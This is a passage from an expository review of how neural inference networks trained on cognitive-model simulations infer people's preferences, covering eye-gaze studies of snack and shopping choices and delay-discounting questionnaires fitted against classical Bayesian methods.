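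w₁ × (gain from one more sample of the item) + w₂ × (gain from learning the item's true value) + w₃ × (gain from learning every item's true value) − cost of the sample − w₄.

The first three weights add up to one, and w₄ stands for the cost of later samples. The true gain from further looking always lies between the gain from one sample and the gain from complete knowledge, so a weighted average of the three gains is a reasonable estimate. For the unseen snack in the example, the three gains are less than 0.0001, 0.057 and 0.097.

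To find good weights, they drew 8,000 sets at random and simulated 100 decisions with each. They then ran further simulations for the most promising sets and kept the best 80. They kept 80 because quite different weights earned almost the same payoff but produced different patterns of gaze, and people need not all have settled on the same ones. In a simplified version of the task, for which they could compute the optimum, the method earned at least 92 per cent of the best possible reward. They did not verify how close it comes to the optimum in the full model.

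People are also unlikely to pick the best next step every time, so the model applies the softmax rule to looking too. The simulated chooser takes each possible step, including stopping, with probability proportional to exp(β × VOC). The fitted β is 364, so a step is about six times as likely as another whose VOC is 0.005 lower.

### Why gaze carries information about value

In this model, the chooser's preferences influence her gaze through her estimates of what each option is worth. Suppose she estimates the values of three snacks at 1.0, 0.8 and −0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.8. There is a 40 per cent chance that the second snack is worth more than 1.0, and the same chance that the first is worth less than 0.8, so looking at either could easily change her choice. The third snack has only a 3 per cent chance of being worth more than 1.0, so looking at it again would usually not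 change her choice. She therefore looks back and forth between the first two, and an observer who sees that she has stopped looking at the third can infer that she probably does not like it much.

Uncertainty also affects where she looks. If she had never looked at the third snack, her estimate of it would be 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and its chance of beating the leader would be 16 per cent. It might then be worth looking at before a better snack that she has already studied at length. A single glance may therefore show that she likes a snack or that she knows little about it. Returning to a snack after a long look is better evidence that she likes it, because she has less left to learn about it.

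When someone chooses between only two snacks, where she looks reveals much less about which one she prefers. Her choice can change because the better snack turns out worse than expected or because the worse one turns out better, and these are equally likely if she is equally uncertain about both. She should therefore look at the snack she knows less about, regardless of which she prefers. The total amount of looking still shows how close the snacks are in value, because a large difference takes fewer samples to detect.

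The attentional drift diffusion model can lead an observer to the opposite conclusion from the same gaze. Suppose a person looks for a long time at one of three snacks and then takes it. If she looked at it that long by chance, her gaze gave the snack an advantage, and the observer should give the choice less weight as evidence that she likes it. If she kept looking because her estimate of the snack's value was high, the long look is further evidence that she likes it. Both effects can occur at once, and the fitted model of Callaway and colleagues includes both.

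### Fitting the model to the snack data

Callaway and colleagues fitted the model to the even-numbered trials of both experiments and tested it on the odd-numbered ones. The model had five free parameters, with the same values used for choices between two snacks and among three. Any difference in the predictions for the two experiments therefore comes from the model's structure or the snacks on offer.

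| Parameter | Estimate | What the estimate means |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in each sample (σ) | 2.60 | The noise is much larger than the differences between snacks |
| Cost of a sample | 0.00373 | A second of looking costs about a tenth of a rating point |
| Cost of a gaze shift | 0.00995 | Equal to 0.27 seconds of looking |
| Prior bias | 0.58 | The chooser expects an average rating only 58 per cent as high as the true one |
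| Reliability of looking (β) | 364 | She usually, but not always, takes the best next step |

The prior bias helps explain why people choose what they look at. In the two-snack experiment the average rating was about 3.5, but a chooser with the fitted bias expects about 2.0. In the model's units, an average snack is then worth 0.56 more than she expects. If she looks at it for a second, her estimate rises from 0 to 0.33 on average, while her estimate of an equally good snack she has not looked at stays at 0. With an unbiased prior, looking at an average snack would on average leave her estimate unchanged. Callaway and colleagues also fitted versions with no bias and with the strongest bias, in which the chooser expects an average rating of zero. The moderate version described the full range of behaviour best. Participants may well arrive with such a prior, because the researchers remove the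 snacks that participants dislike, and the remaining ones are better than the food people usually come across.

The fit treats each person's ratings as the true values of the snacks and estimates their mental limits, whereas inferring preferences means estimating the values themselves. In both cases, nobody can compute the probability of a whole sequence of fixations under this model, which is the difficulty that makes inference networks attractive. Callaway and colleagues reduced each trial to four facts: the choice, the number of fixations, the total time spent looking and the share of that time given to each snack. For each of 70,000 candidate sets of parameters, they ran 50,000 simulations of each combination of ratings. They sorted the times into broad bins and counted how often the simulations matched the person on all four facts.

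This summary discards the order in which the person looked at the snacks, and that order matters a good deal for inferring what she likes. The procedure recovered most of the five parameters fairly accurately from simulated data, though some were only weakly identifiable and repeated runs gave slightly different answers.

### Patterns the model reproduced

On the odd-numbered trials, the model reproduced how choices depended on the ratings, and roughly how the number of fixations and the time spent looking grew as the choice became harder. It also reproduced three patterns in fixation length. The last fixation was shorter than the others because the decision cut it off, earlier fixations became longer as a trial went on, and fixations were much longer with two snacks than with three. In the model, the second and third patterns occur because a person's estimates become more precise as she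 looks. A fairly precise estimate takes more samples to change, and with only two snacks to look at she reaches that precision sooner.

People tended to look next at the snack they had looked at less. This is partly unavoidable, because the next shift cannot go to the snack already in view, which has usually had the most viewing time. With three snacks, Callaway and colleagues could avoid this problem by comparing only the two out of view. People still tended to turn to the one they had looked at less.

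The evidence that value affects where people look comes mainly from the three-snack experiment. People spent more time looking at the snacks they had rated higher, and their first fixation lasted longer if it landed on one of these. They looked at the worst snack about as often as chance would predict at first, then less and less as the trial went on, as one would expect if they were gradually finding out what they wanted. If good snacks simply caught the eye, people should have avoided the worst one from the beginning.

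Callaway and colleagues also examined the third fixation. After looking at two of the three snacks, a person can look at the unseen one or go back to the first. In the model, going back makes sense only if the first two snacks both seem good, so that the unseen one has the lowest estimate. People did go back more often when they had given the first snack a high rating. On the fourth fixation, people who had looked at all three snacks were more likely to return to the first the further its rating exceeded that of the second. Both patterns are hard to explain if gaze moves independently of the estimates.

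### Patterns it missed

With two snacks, simulated people too often chose after a single fixation, as the chooser in the worked example would. Real people seem inclined to look at both snacks at least once, even when doing so has little benefit according to the model. Callaway and colleagues suggest that an aversion to uncertainty might explain this. The model also underestimated how strongly people choosing between two snacks favoured the one they had looked at last. With three snacks, it made the first two fixations too short, and the total looking time too long when the snacks were close in value.

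The model also exaggerated how much the balance between value and uncertainty affects the next fixation. The chooser has probably dropped a snack that has received very little attention, so the model predicts that she will sometimes prefer to return to one she has already studied. This tendency is also present in the data, but it is much weaker. The attentional drift diffusion model fitted this pattern and some others better, although it had the advantage of drawing its fixations from the recorded ones.

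People may restrict their attention to the best two items, or they may follow a looser rule in which the chance of looking at an item rises with its estimated value. Callaway and colleagues say that more data would be needed to distinguish these rules. The difference would matter most for the worst item, because under the looser rule a late glance at it is less surprising and is weaker evidence of the chooser's preferences.

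A network trained on the model's simulated gaze would also learn these errors. For instance, it would learn that a person facing two snacks often looks at only one before choosing, and it could misread a real person who glances at the other out of habit. Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026), in *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, question whether gaze influences the choice or the choice influences gaze, with evidence that some of the gaze towards the chosen snack comes after the decision.

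## Food choices: inferring preferences from gaze

If people's preferences guide where they look, a network trained on simulated gaze should be able to infer what a real person likes from their gaze. Russek, Callaway and Griffiths (2023) tried this with choices between foods in *Inverting Cognitive Models with Machine Learning to Infer Preferences from Fixations*. They presented the work at a workshop and published a journal version, *Inverting Cognitive Models With Neural Networks to Infer Preferences From Fixations*, in 2024. The findings below come from the paper's abstract, which gives no effect sizes and does not describe the networks.

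### What gaze can add to a choice

A person's choice among three snacks shows which one they like most, but not by how much, or which they like second best. Suppose the values of snacks follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the person always chooses the snack they value most. From the choice alone, an observer's best estimates are 0.85 for the chosen snack and −0.42 for each of the others, because nothing distinguishes those two. If the person's gaze also revealed which snack came second, the estimates would become 0.85, 0 and −0.85. The observer's average squared error is 1 with no information, 0.64 with the choice, and 0.52 with the full ranking. Learning the order of the two unchosen snacks therefore reduces the error by about a third as much as learning the choice does.

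Gaze can also show how close the snacks are in value. When there are only two snacks, this is most of what gaze can add to the choice itself. It may also help identify choices that don't reflect the person's preferences. In the first snack experiment described above, students took the lower-rated snack 22 per cent of the time, and an observer who sees only the choice would rank the two snacks wrongly on all of those trials.

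The other advantage of gaze is that it is available before the choice. An observer can see a person's first fixation within a second, without waiting for her to finish deciding.

### How a network can read a sequence of fixations

The number of fixations varies from choice to choice, but the simplest networks take a fixed number of inputs. A modeller could add up the time spent on each snack, but this would discard the order of the fixations. For example, one person might look at the left snack for 0.3 seconds, the middle one for 0.6 and the right one for 0.3, then go back to the left and the right for 0.5 seconds each. Another might look left for 0.4 seconds, right for 0.8, at the middle for 0.3, left again for 0.4 and at the middle again for 0.3. Both spend 0.8 seconds on the left snack, 0.6 on the middle one and 0.8 on the right one. But the first person doesn't return to the middle snack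 and the second doesn't return to the right one, so according to the optimal-sampling model, they probably dislike different snacks.

A recurrent network keeps the order by reading one fixation at a time. The following is only an illustration, and Russek and colleagues may have used something else. The network has a memory m, a list of perhaps 50 numbers that all start at zero. It receives each fixation as four numbers, x. Three of them mark the snack in view, and the fourth is the duration, so the first person's opening look is (1, 0, 0, 0.3). After each fixation the memory changes to

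m_new = g(A m + B x),

where A and B are tables of weights and g is a simple function that keeps the numbers within bounds. A third table, C, turns the memory into an estimate of each snack's value, C m.

The modeller trains the network on simulated fixations by adjusting A, B and C. The network can learn from these simulations that returning to a snack is informative, so the modeller doesn't have to build this in. The modeller can compute C m after any fixation, so the same network can estimate the values before the person chooses. She can also add the choice as a final input.

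### What the networks recovered

Russek and colleagues first tested their networks on simulated fixations. The networks could infer the preferences the cognitive model had used to generate the fixations, so simulated gaze contains information about value that a network can extract. But the same cognitive model produced both the training and test data, so the networks could have succeeded even if real people move their eyes in an entirely different way.

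The second test used real fixations and compared the networks' estimates with the preferences people reported. Pretraining on simulated data could improve these estimates, presumably for the same reason as with gambles. The abstract omits how much human data the networks had, which matters because the benefit should shrink with more human data.

The approach gave what the abstract calls "a slight improvement" over inferring preferences from the choice alone. Reported preferences are noisy, so no method could predict them perfectly. Gaze may also be more closely related to the choice than to the values behind it. In *Looking Time Predicts Choice but Not Aesthetic Value* (Isham and Geng, 2013), people chose which of two objects was more pleasing or, in a second experiment, which looked more organic, and separately rated the objects' beauty. In both experiments, fixation measures predicted the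 choices better than they predicted the ratings. If the same is true of snacks, an observer who sees the choice already has much of the information that gaze provides.

According to the abstract, the networks could also predict preferences before the person chose. For an assistant, this could be more useful than the slight gain in accuracy, because a suggestion helps most while the user is still deciding.

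### Predicting purchases without a cognitive model

A network can also learn to predict choices directly from recorded gaze, without any model of how the chooser thinks. In *STARE*, Unger, Tuzhilin and Wedel (2025) divided each picture of a shelf or web page into regions, such as individual products, and converted every eye position into labels for the regions it fell in. They fed these labels to a network that other researchers had pretrained on a large collection of time series, and added layers that relate horizontal to vertical eye movements, or the movements of one eye to those of the other. STARE also benefits from pretraining, but on general-purpose data instead of simulated choices.

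The market research company PRS in Vivo supplied recordings of 163 people shopping from eight digital supermarket shelves. The shelves displayed 244 products, and people could take any number of them. They made 701 purchases in 308 sessions, averaging about 27 fixations per session. A second dataset contained raw movement data for both eyes of 112 people, who each chose one of four computers on a comparison page.

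| Task | STARE | Best competing network |
|---|---|---|
| Shelves: did the person buy this product? (accuracy) | 0.628 | 0.597 |
| Shelves: how many items did the person take? (typical error) | 0.761 | 0.817 |
| Computers: which one did the person choose? (accuracy) | 0.798 | 0.789 |

The shelf task is hard, and the result is modest. On another measure, STARE would rank a product the person bought above one they left on the shelf about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

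Unger and colleagues also gave the network only the beginning of each shelf recording. Its accuracy was 0.348 with the first 10 per cent of the fixations, 0.468 with 65 per cent, and 0.628 with all of them, rising more steeply after 65 per cent. Accuracy was 0.530 with the first five seconds of gaze and reached its maximum by ten seconds. They conclude that STARE can predict choices reliably at an early stage, "presumably before participants have reached their choice decisions".

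The early figures don't justify much confidence in that conclusion. Chance is 50 per cent on a yes-or-no question, so if these figures measure the same task as the table, the network did worse than chance with 65 per cent of the fixations. Also, nobody measured when the shoppers made up their minds, and a shopper who picks several products may have decided on the first long before she finishes.

STARE both learns from and predicts purchases, so it needs no ratings. But its predictions don't measure how much a customer likes what she buys. If she bought lentils only because she overlooked the chickpeas, a prediction of lentils would still count as correct.

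### Two predictions about gaze and choice

A network can use gaze to predict a choice without modelling why the two are related, but inverting a cognitive model depends on a correct explanation of that relationship. Zylberberg and colleagues tested two predictions of models in which gaze influences the choice, mainly the attentional drift diffusion model. The team included Ian Krajbich, who helped introduce that model.

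The first prediction concerns the last fixation. In the attentional model, moving the eyes from the right snack to the left one changes the drift of the evidence by

d (r_left − θ r_right) − d (θ r_left − r_right) = d (1 − θ)(r_left + r_right).

The effect of gaze therefore grows with the sum of the ratings. With the parameter values fitted to the first snack experiment, it is 0.56 per second for two snacks rated 2 and 2.24 per second for two snacks rated 8. People should be more likely to choose the snack they looked at last when both snacks are excellent than when both are mediocre.

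Zylberberg and colleagues tested this in four sets of food choices, including the first snack experiment. They sorted the trials by the sum of the two ratings and measured how well the last fixation predicted the choice, controlling for the difference between the ratings. In each dataset, the link between the last fixation and the choice either did not change significantly or became significantly weaker as the sum of the ratings increased.

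The second prediction is that the chosen snack will have a larger lead in looking time when the choice contradicts the person's ratings than when it agrees with them. Suppose that by chance she looks mostly at the lower-rated snack in 100 trials and mostly at the higher-rated one in another 100. If looking influences choice, she might choose the lower-rated snack in 35 of the first hundred trials and 10 of the second. She would then have chosen the snack she looked at more in 35 of the 45 choices that contradict her ratings (78 per cent), but in only 90 of the 155 that agree with them (58 per cent).

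Simulations of the attentional model showed this difference clearly, but the human data did not. Zylberberg and colleagues examined seven datasets from six studies, analysing two versions of one study separately. None of the datasets showed a significant difference in the lead (p > 0.13 in every case). A null result that recurs in all seven is harder to dismiss than one from a single small study.

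Errors in the ratings might still hide a real difference between choices that follow a person's preferences and choices that contradict them. Some choices that seem contradictory may match what she really wanted, and counting them as contradictory would make the two groups look more alike. The researchers added noise to the snacks' values in the attentional model, but it still did not match the data. They leave open whether noise in the rating process itself, or a shift of attention between qualities such as taste and calories, could explain the result.

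### A model in which gaze follows the decision

To account for these findings, Zylberberg and colleagues built a model in which gaze does not influence the choice. The person gathers noisy evidence about the difference in value between the two snacks until it reaches a threshold. At that moment she is equally likely to be looking at either snack. She then moves her eyes to the snack she has chosen and presses the key. Her eyes usually get there before she presses the key, so her last fixation is usually on the chosen snack.

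For example, she might decide on the left snack 1.5 seconds into a trial while looking at the right one. If her eyes take 0.35 seconds to move and her hand takes 0.6, she looks at the left snack from 1.85 seconds until she presses the key at 2.1. A recording would show her looking at the left snack just before the key press, although she had decided before her eyes moved.

The researchers fitted this model to the choices and response times in the first snack experiment, without using the gaze data. The model still reproduced people's tendency to choose the snack they looked at last and the gradual shift of their gaze towards the chosen snack before they responded. It also correctly predicted that neither of the two effects the researchers had tested for would appear.

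The model also implies that the shift should continue after the key press, because on some trials the hand is faster than the eyes. Most participants did look at the chosen snack more in the 200 milliseconds after the response than in the 200 milliseconds before it. This is not clear evidence, though, because in these experiments the unchosen snack usually disappears as soon as the person responds. Other experiments also suggest that some looking follows a decision. In *The effect of gaze-contingent stimulus elimination on preference judgments*, gaze kept drifting towards the chosen picture's side of the screen after both pictures had vanished, until the person responded. People had nothing left to inspect, although they may still have been thinking about the pictures.

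In *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*, Sepulveda, Usher and colleagues (2020) asked people sometimes to pick the snack they liked and sometimes the one they disliked. When people were picking the one they disliked, the relation between the last fixation and value reversed, and they tended to look last at the worse snack, which they were about to select. The researchers explain this by proposing that attention favours evidence relevant to the current goal. Zylberberg and colleagues suggest that people may instead be looking at whatever they have already decided to pick. On either account, a late fixation is better evidence of what someone is going to select than of what they like.

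### What the new model does not explain

The model in which gaze follows the decision underestimates how well looking time predicts choice. People who looked at the first snack for longer were more likely to choose it, even when they then looked at the other one. This link was statistically significant in trials with two or three looks, but not in those with four or five. The model predicts no link in any of these trials, because in it the decision comes after the first look. Some relation between gaze and preference therefore seems to arise while people are still deciding.

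The delay between the decision and the eye movement is also uncertain. The model assumes that the eyes reach the chosen snack 0.35 seconds after the decision on average, but in trained monkeys the eyes move about 0.1 seconds after the decision signal in the brain. One of the paper's reviewers argued that the longer delay probably includes some further deciding. Zylberberg and colleagues accept that the estimate is long, but found that changing it altered the size of the predicted effects but not their pattern.

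They then combined the two accounts, so that gaze influenced the decision before it was made and followed it afterwards. This improved the predictions about the last fixation, but the combined model still wrongly predicted a larger lead in looking time for choices that contradicted the ratings. It also underestimated how strongly the duration of the first look predicted choice.

The optimal-sampling model had the same problem. In the simulations Callaway supplied, the link between the last look and the choice grew strongly with the overall value of the snacks, and the lead in looking time was larger for choices that contradicted the ratings. Both errors come from the chooser's prior bias, which looking corrects. With the fitted parameters, a second of looking raises her estimate by 0.3 for a snack that is 0.5 better than she expected and by 0.9 for one that is 1.5 better, so looking helps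 good snacks more. The similar model by Jang and colleagues also failed. For choices that took about 1.5 seconds, it predicted that people would tend to take the snack they had looked at less.

All of these tests used pairs of snacks. The best evidence that people's estimates of value guide their gaze comes from choices among three snacks, where people gradually stopped looking at the worst one. Zylberberg and colleagues did not test that pattern. Experiments also suggest that looking has some influence on choice. Zylberberg and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that directing people's attention to an option usually raises the chance that they choose it by 2 to 4 percentage points from an even split. The effect would be much larger if people discounted the option they weren't looking at by 70 per cent, as the original fit of the attentional model implies. In *Dynamic attribute activation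 explains gaze biases in choice*, Yang and Bhatia (2026) report three studies in which people thought aloud while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. They argue that looking at an option brings its attributes to mind, and that this affects choice less when the option's desirability conflicts with the person's goal. Gaze before a response probably reflects both the process of deciding and its result, as Zylberberg and colleagues also conclude.

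### What late fixations mean for an inference network

Zylberberg and colleagues do not discuss inference networks, so the consequences described here are extrapolated from their results. The abstract by Russek and colleagues does not name the cognitive model that generated the training data, but two of the colleagues, Callaway and Griffiths, had helped develop the optimal-sampling model. Training data from that model or the attentional one would include no cases of a person looking at a snack because she had already chosen it, so a network trained on such data could draw the wrong inferences from these looks in real people.

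Suppose someone looks at each of two snacks for one second, decides on the right-hand one, and keeps looking at it for another 0.4 seconds before she presses the key. The right-hand snack has then received 58 per cent of her gaze. An observer who assumes that people discount whatever they aren't looking at to 0.3 of its value would conclude that gaze gave the right-hand snack an advantage. He would calculate that a right-hand snack she rates 5 could be as likely to be chosen as a left-hand one she rates 6, so he would treat her choice as weak evidence that she prefers the right-hand snack. But if the extra look came after the decision, it didn't affect her choice, and he has no reason to treat the choice as weaker evidence because of it. A network trained on the optimal-sampling model might make the different mistake of treating the extra look as further evidence of the snack's value, which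 would count the same decision twice.

Fine-tuning on enough human data could correct these errors, because real recordings include late looks together with people's ratings.

A prediction made before the key press may still come after the person has decided. If the last few tenths of a second of gaze mostly show which snack she has settled on, a network that uses them is detecting a decision already made. The prediction could still save an assistant a moment, but it would come too late to help her decide. STARE's accuracy rises more steeply towards the end of the recordings, which fits this explanation, but it could equally mean that the earlier looks had not yet provided enough information.

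Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by removing the last half-second of gaze before each response and retraining the network, both with and without the person's choice as an input. They would compare each version's estimates with people's ratings on new trials. If late looks only reflect the decision, removing them should make the estimates worse only when the network isn't given the choice. If they also carry information about how much the person likes the snacks, removing them should make the estimates worse in both cases. Since the delay between decision and response varies, the researchers would need to repeat the comparison with shorter and longer cuts.

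Experiments that ask people to pick the snack they dislike offer another test. A network trained only on ordinary choices could estimate the snacks' values from gaze in these trials, with no input indicating that the instruction had changed. If it gave a higher value to the snack the person was about to pick as disliked, it would have learned to predict what people will select rather than what they like.

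## Patience: inferring how people discount the future from 27 choices

Researchers can more easily check a network's estimates against Bayes' rule with choices between sums of money than with gaze data, because the probabilities of such choices are easy to compute. They can apply classical statistics to the same cognitive model and compare the results.

Most people value a payment less the longer they have to wait for it, which psychologists call delay discounting. The usual formula is hyperbolic:

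V = A / (1 + kD),

where A is the amount, D is the delay in days, and V is what the delayed payment is worth to the person today. The discounting rate k measures her impatience.

Suppose she finds 55 dollars today and 75 dollars in 61 days equally attractive. Then 55 = 75 / (1 + 61k), so k is (75/55 − 1) / 61, or about 0.006. People are seldom exactly indifferent, but each choice sets a rough upper or lower limit on k, and further choices narrow the range. If she takes the 55 dollars, her k is probably above 0.006. If she would also rather have 20 dollars in 35 days than 10 dollars today, her k is probably below 0.029.

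The formula allows people to change their minds as a payment approaches. If k is 0.02, 75 dollars in 61 days is worth 33.78 dollars today, so she takes the 55 dollars now. If both payments were a year further off, the 75 dollars would be worth 7.88 dollars today and the 55 dollars would be worth 6.63, so she would plan to wait for the larger payment. Under exponential discounting, a payment loses the same percentage of its value with every day of delay. The extra year would then shrink both values in the same proportion, and she would never switch.

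Clinicians are interested in discounting because people with substance use problems tend to discount more steeply than others. They often measure it with the monetary choice questionnaire, which gives everybody the same 27 choices between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. *Comparing likelihood-based and likelihood-free approaches to fitting and comparing models* (Kvam, Sokratous and colleagues, 2025) used this questionnaire to test inference networks against classical methods.

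### Three models of the same answers

Kvam and colleagues compared three cognitive models. The hyperbolic model combines the formula above with the softmax rule, so a person chooses the delayed payment with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−m d)), where d is the delayed payment's value today minus the immediate payment. The parameter m measures how consistent she is, as α did in the first section, although the paper's text describes the opposite effect. If k is 0.003, the delayed 75 dollars are worth 63.40 dollars today. She then waits for them with probability 0.70 if m is 0.1, and almost certainly if m is 1.

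The hyperboloid model adds a parameter s for how she perceives time, and replaces kD in the formula with (kD)^s. If s is below 1, an extra day matters less when the wait is already long. This makes k harder to determine, because someone with s = 1 and k = 0.006 is indifferent between the 55 and the 75 dollars, and so is someone with s = 0.5 and k = 0.0022. Distinguishing between them requires questions with other delays.

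In the direct difference model, she does not work out what each payment is worth. She weighs the extra money against the extra wait, and prefers to wait if

w (A₂^u − A₁^u) − (1 − w)(D₂^v − D₁^v) > 0,

where 2 marks the later payment and 1 the earlier one. The weight w is the attention she gives to money as opposed to time, and u and v describe how sensitive she is to larger amounts and longer delays. If u and v are both 1, the example sets 20 dollars against 61 days, and she is indifferent when w is 0.75. Noise again makes her choices variable.

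### The network and the classical methods

For each model, Kvam and colleagues simulated 100,000 people answering the questionnaire and trained a separate network on their answers. Each network takes 27 numbers as input, with 1 for each delayed payment chosen and 0 for each immediate one. It has three hidden layers of 100, 66 and 33 nodes, and it outputs one estimate for each parameter. Training minimised squared error, so the network should return the posterior mean.

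The simulated people's parameters were drawn from deliberately broad priors. The logarithm of k had a normal distribution with mean −5 and standard deviation 3, and the logarithm of m had a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 5. If these are natural logarithms, the median k is 0.0067, and about two thirds of the simulated people have a k between 0.0003 and 0.14. The parameters s, u and v each had a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and w was equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

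Both classical methods used Markov chain Monte Carlo. One fitted each person separately, with the same prior as the network's training data. The other was hierarchical, meaning it estimated each person's parameters together with the distribution of those parameters across a group of 200 people.

On new simulated people, all three methods recovered k and m in the hyperbolic model about equally well. All were less accurate for very patient and very impatient people, who give the same answer to every question. In the other models, every method estimated w well but sensitivity to time poorly. The network estimated u and v slightly better than the other methods did. No method can beat the exact posterior mean on average squared error, so the classical runs were probably slightly inexact. They also reported the most probable value rather than the mean.

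The classical methods took about 220 seconds to fit 300 people and more than 2,000 seconds to fit 3,000. The network took 105 seconds for 300 people and 120 seconds for 3,000, nearly all of it for simulation and training. These times come from single runs on a desktop computer, and Kvam and colleagues present them only as an illustration.

They also trained a network to identify which model had generated a person's answers. It was right about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing and 51 per cent for WAIC, the best of the standard statistical criteria they tried. Its most common error was mistaking answers from the hyperbolic model for hyperboloid ones, which is understandable because the hyperbolic model is the hyperboloid model with s fixed at 1.

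### Real respondents

Kvam and colleagues then applied the networks to answers from real people. Some had been dependent on heroin, amphetamines or several substances and were now abstinent, others were siblings of people in that group, and the rest were healthy controls. The reported total is 784 people, but the six group sizes add up to 864.

The network's estimates of k, the discounting rate in the hyperbolic model, agreed almost perfectly with those of the hierarchical method. Their estimates of m agreed less well, with a correlation of 0.55. In the direct difference model, the two methods agreed on w but not on u or v, and their estimates of u were negatively correlated, mainly because of a few outliers. The agreement on k shows that the network does the statistical inference properly, but not that the respondents discount hyperbolically, since both methods assume they do.

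Controls discounted least, as expected, but the evidence for a difference between the groups was weak. The answers were only 1.45 times as probable with a group difference in the hyperbolic k as without one. For w, the ratio was 2.92.

The network that identifies models assigned 550 people to the hyperbolic model, 215 to the direct difference model and 99 to the hyperboloid one. Kvam and colleagues explain that with only 27 answers the comparison favours the simplest model. In their own simulations, however, the network assigned only 51 per cent of the hyperbolic people to the hyperbolic model, and far fewer of the people simulated from the other two models. Any mixture of these simulated people would therefore be very unlikely to produce the 64 per cent found among the respondents. Probably either the respondents' parameters are distributed differently from those in the training data, or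 their answers follow none of the three models closely.

### How the training prior pulls the estimates

The estimates of v for real respondents bunched around 0.7, close to the average in the training data. Kvam and colleagues suspect that the answers contained too little information about sensitivity to time, so the network defaulted to roughly that average. One of the two payments is always immediate, which leaves little variety in the delays. The hierarchical method had a similar problem with s in the hyperboloid model, but its estimates bunched around a value inferred from the respondents themselves.

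A prior has this effect whenever answers are few. Suppose log k is measured from the average of the training data, in units of its standard deviation there, and each answer works like a reading of log k with a random error of 3 units. Yes-or-no answers are not really like this, but the pull works in much the same way. The posterior mean after n answers is then

n / (n + 9) × the average reading.

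| Answers | Weight on the answers | Average estimate for a person whose true value is 2 | Squared error across the training population, with the pull | Squared error without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 3.00 |
| 27 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 270 | 0.97 | 1.94 | 0.032 | 0.033 |

The pull makes the estimates more accurate on average if the people resemble the training population. It helps most when there are few answers, because an extreme estimate from three answers is more likely to be due to chance than to an extreme person. But the pull can make the estimates less accurate if a clinic tests only people whose true value is about 2. With 27 answers, it raises their expected squared error from 0.33 to 0.44. With three answers, it still reduces their error, from 3.00 to 2.44, because the random error is so large.

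A biased estimate for one person may be acceptable if it is less noisy. The bias matters more for a group, because averaging over many patients reduces random errors but not the pull toward the training average. The clinic would estimate its patients' average at 1.5 however many it tested. If it compared them with people at the training average, it would underestimate the difference by a quarter. The patients' ranking would be more reliable, because pulling everybody by the same fraction doesn't change their order. But the fraction is the same only if everybody answers the same questions. Somebody who skipped half the questionnaire would appear closer to average than an equally impatient person who finished it.

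The hierarchical method avoids much of this bias by pulling each person's estimate towards the average of the group being tested. An ordinary inference network handles one person at a time, so it cannot use the others' choices to correct a wrong prior.

The prior pulls the estimate most strongly when someone chooses the delayed payment all 27 times. Her k could be just low enough to produce these answers or a hundred times lower. The network estimates her log k as the average among simulated people who gave the same answers, so the prior determines how patient she appears within that range.

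### Getting more from twenty questions

A researcher can weaken the pull without asking more questions by getting more information from each answer. Sokratous, Fitch and Kvam (2023), in *How to ask twenty questions and win*, asked people for prices. A choice between two options yields at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. A price between 0 and 20 dollars, given to the nearest 25 cents, can yield about 6.3 bits and takes only about twice as long as a choice.

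Researchers recruited 300 people, chosen to represent the United States population by age, race and sex, and showed each of them 20 gambles, such as a 35 per cent chance of 12 dollars. Participants moved a slider to the most they would pay for each gamble. In the cognitive model, a person starts near an anchor price that depends on the possible payoff. She then imagines winning and losing, which moves her towards higher or lower prices until one price has enough support. The model has five parameters, including α, which describes how much more she values large sums than small ones. A low α means she avoids risk.

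The model's likelihood has no known formula, and fitting the model by older methods takes hours or days per person. After 10 to 20 minutes of simulation and training, the network fitted all 300 people almost instantly. For simulated people, the true and estimated values of the five parameters had correlations of 0.90 to 0.99.

Sokratous and colleagues also examined what happens when the training data do not match the people being tested. They trained networks on three parameter distributions and tested each network on all three. The table gives the correlations for α.

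| Training data | Tested on the original distribution | Tested on the narrow one | Tested on the wide one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Narrow | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| Wide | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.93 |

A moderate mismatch did limited damage, but the largest one ruined the estimates of α. The names "narrow" and "wide" are slightly misleading because the distributions also differ in their average α, which is 0.4 in the narrow one, 0.8 in the original and 2.4 in the wide one. The worst cases therefore involve people far from anybody the network was trained on. Correlations also understate the problem, since they are unaffected by errors that shift or shrink all the estimates together. The low correlations here therefore mean that the mismatch changed even the ranking of the simulated people.

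The real participants did not match the training data well either, with an average estimated α of 0.48, compared with 0.8 in training. If the prior pulled their estimates upwards, they are even more averse to risk than an α of 0.48 implies. Sokratous and colleagues propose using such results to build a better training set, retraining the network for the next study, and repeating the process as data accumulate.

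Retraining needs some care, because the pull makes the estimates vary less than people's true values. In the example with 27 answers, true values with a variance of 1 produce estimates with a variance of 0.75. If a researcher used these estimates as the new prior, the next round's estimates would have a variance of about 0.64, and the simulated population would become more uniform with each round. She could avoid this by drawing the new simulated people from the participants' full posteriors, which include the uncertainty that the point estimates omit.

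To get posteriors of this kind, Kvam and colleagues used dropout. They ran the network 5,000 times on the same answers, each time with a random half of the nodes in one layer switched off, and treated the scatter of its outputs as the posterior. In the direct difference model, u and v were strongly correlated, so the questionnaire could hardly separate them. The correlation disappeared when they fixed v at 0.7. However, the method produces roughly bell-shaped posteriors, and its estimates of uncertainty were sometimes clearly too large or too small.

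### One network for many models

A psychologist normally needs a new network if she changes the model, for example by fixing v at 0.7, or if she changes the questions. Kvam and colleagues removed the need for a new network when the questions change by using a recurrent network, which receives five numbers for each question (the two amounts, the two delays and the person's choice). They trained it on questionnaires of 20 to 200 randomly generated questions. It estimated the parameters about as well as the hierarchical method, and a similar network identified the right model 96 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for the fixed questionnaire. Sensitivity to time remained hard to estimate, even though the new questions contained about eight times as many delays.

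*CogFormer* deals with changes to the model itself. It groups cognitive models into families, whose members differ only in which parameters are free and what affects them, and groups related families into a class. The hyperbolic and hyperboloid models would belong to one family, because fixing s at 1 turns the hyperboloid model into the hyperbolic one. The direct difference model would belong to a different family.

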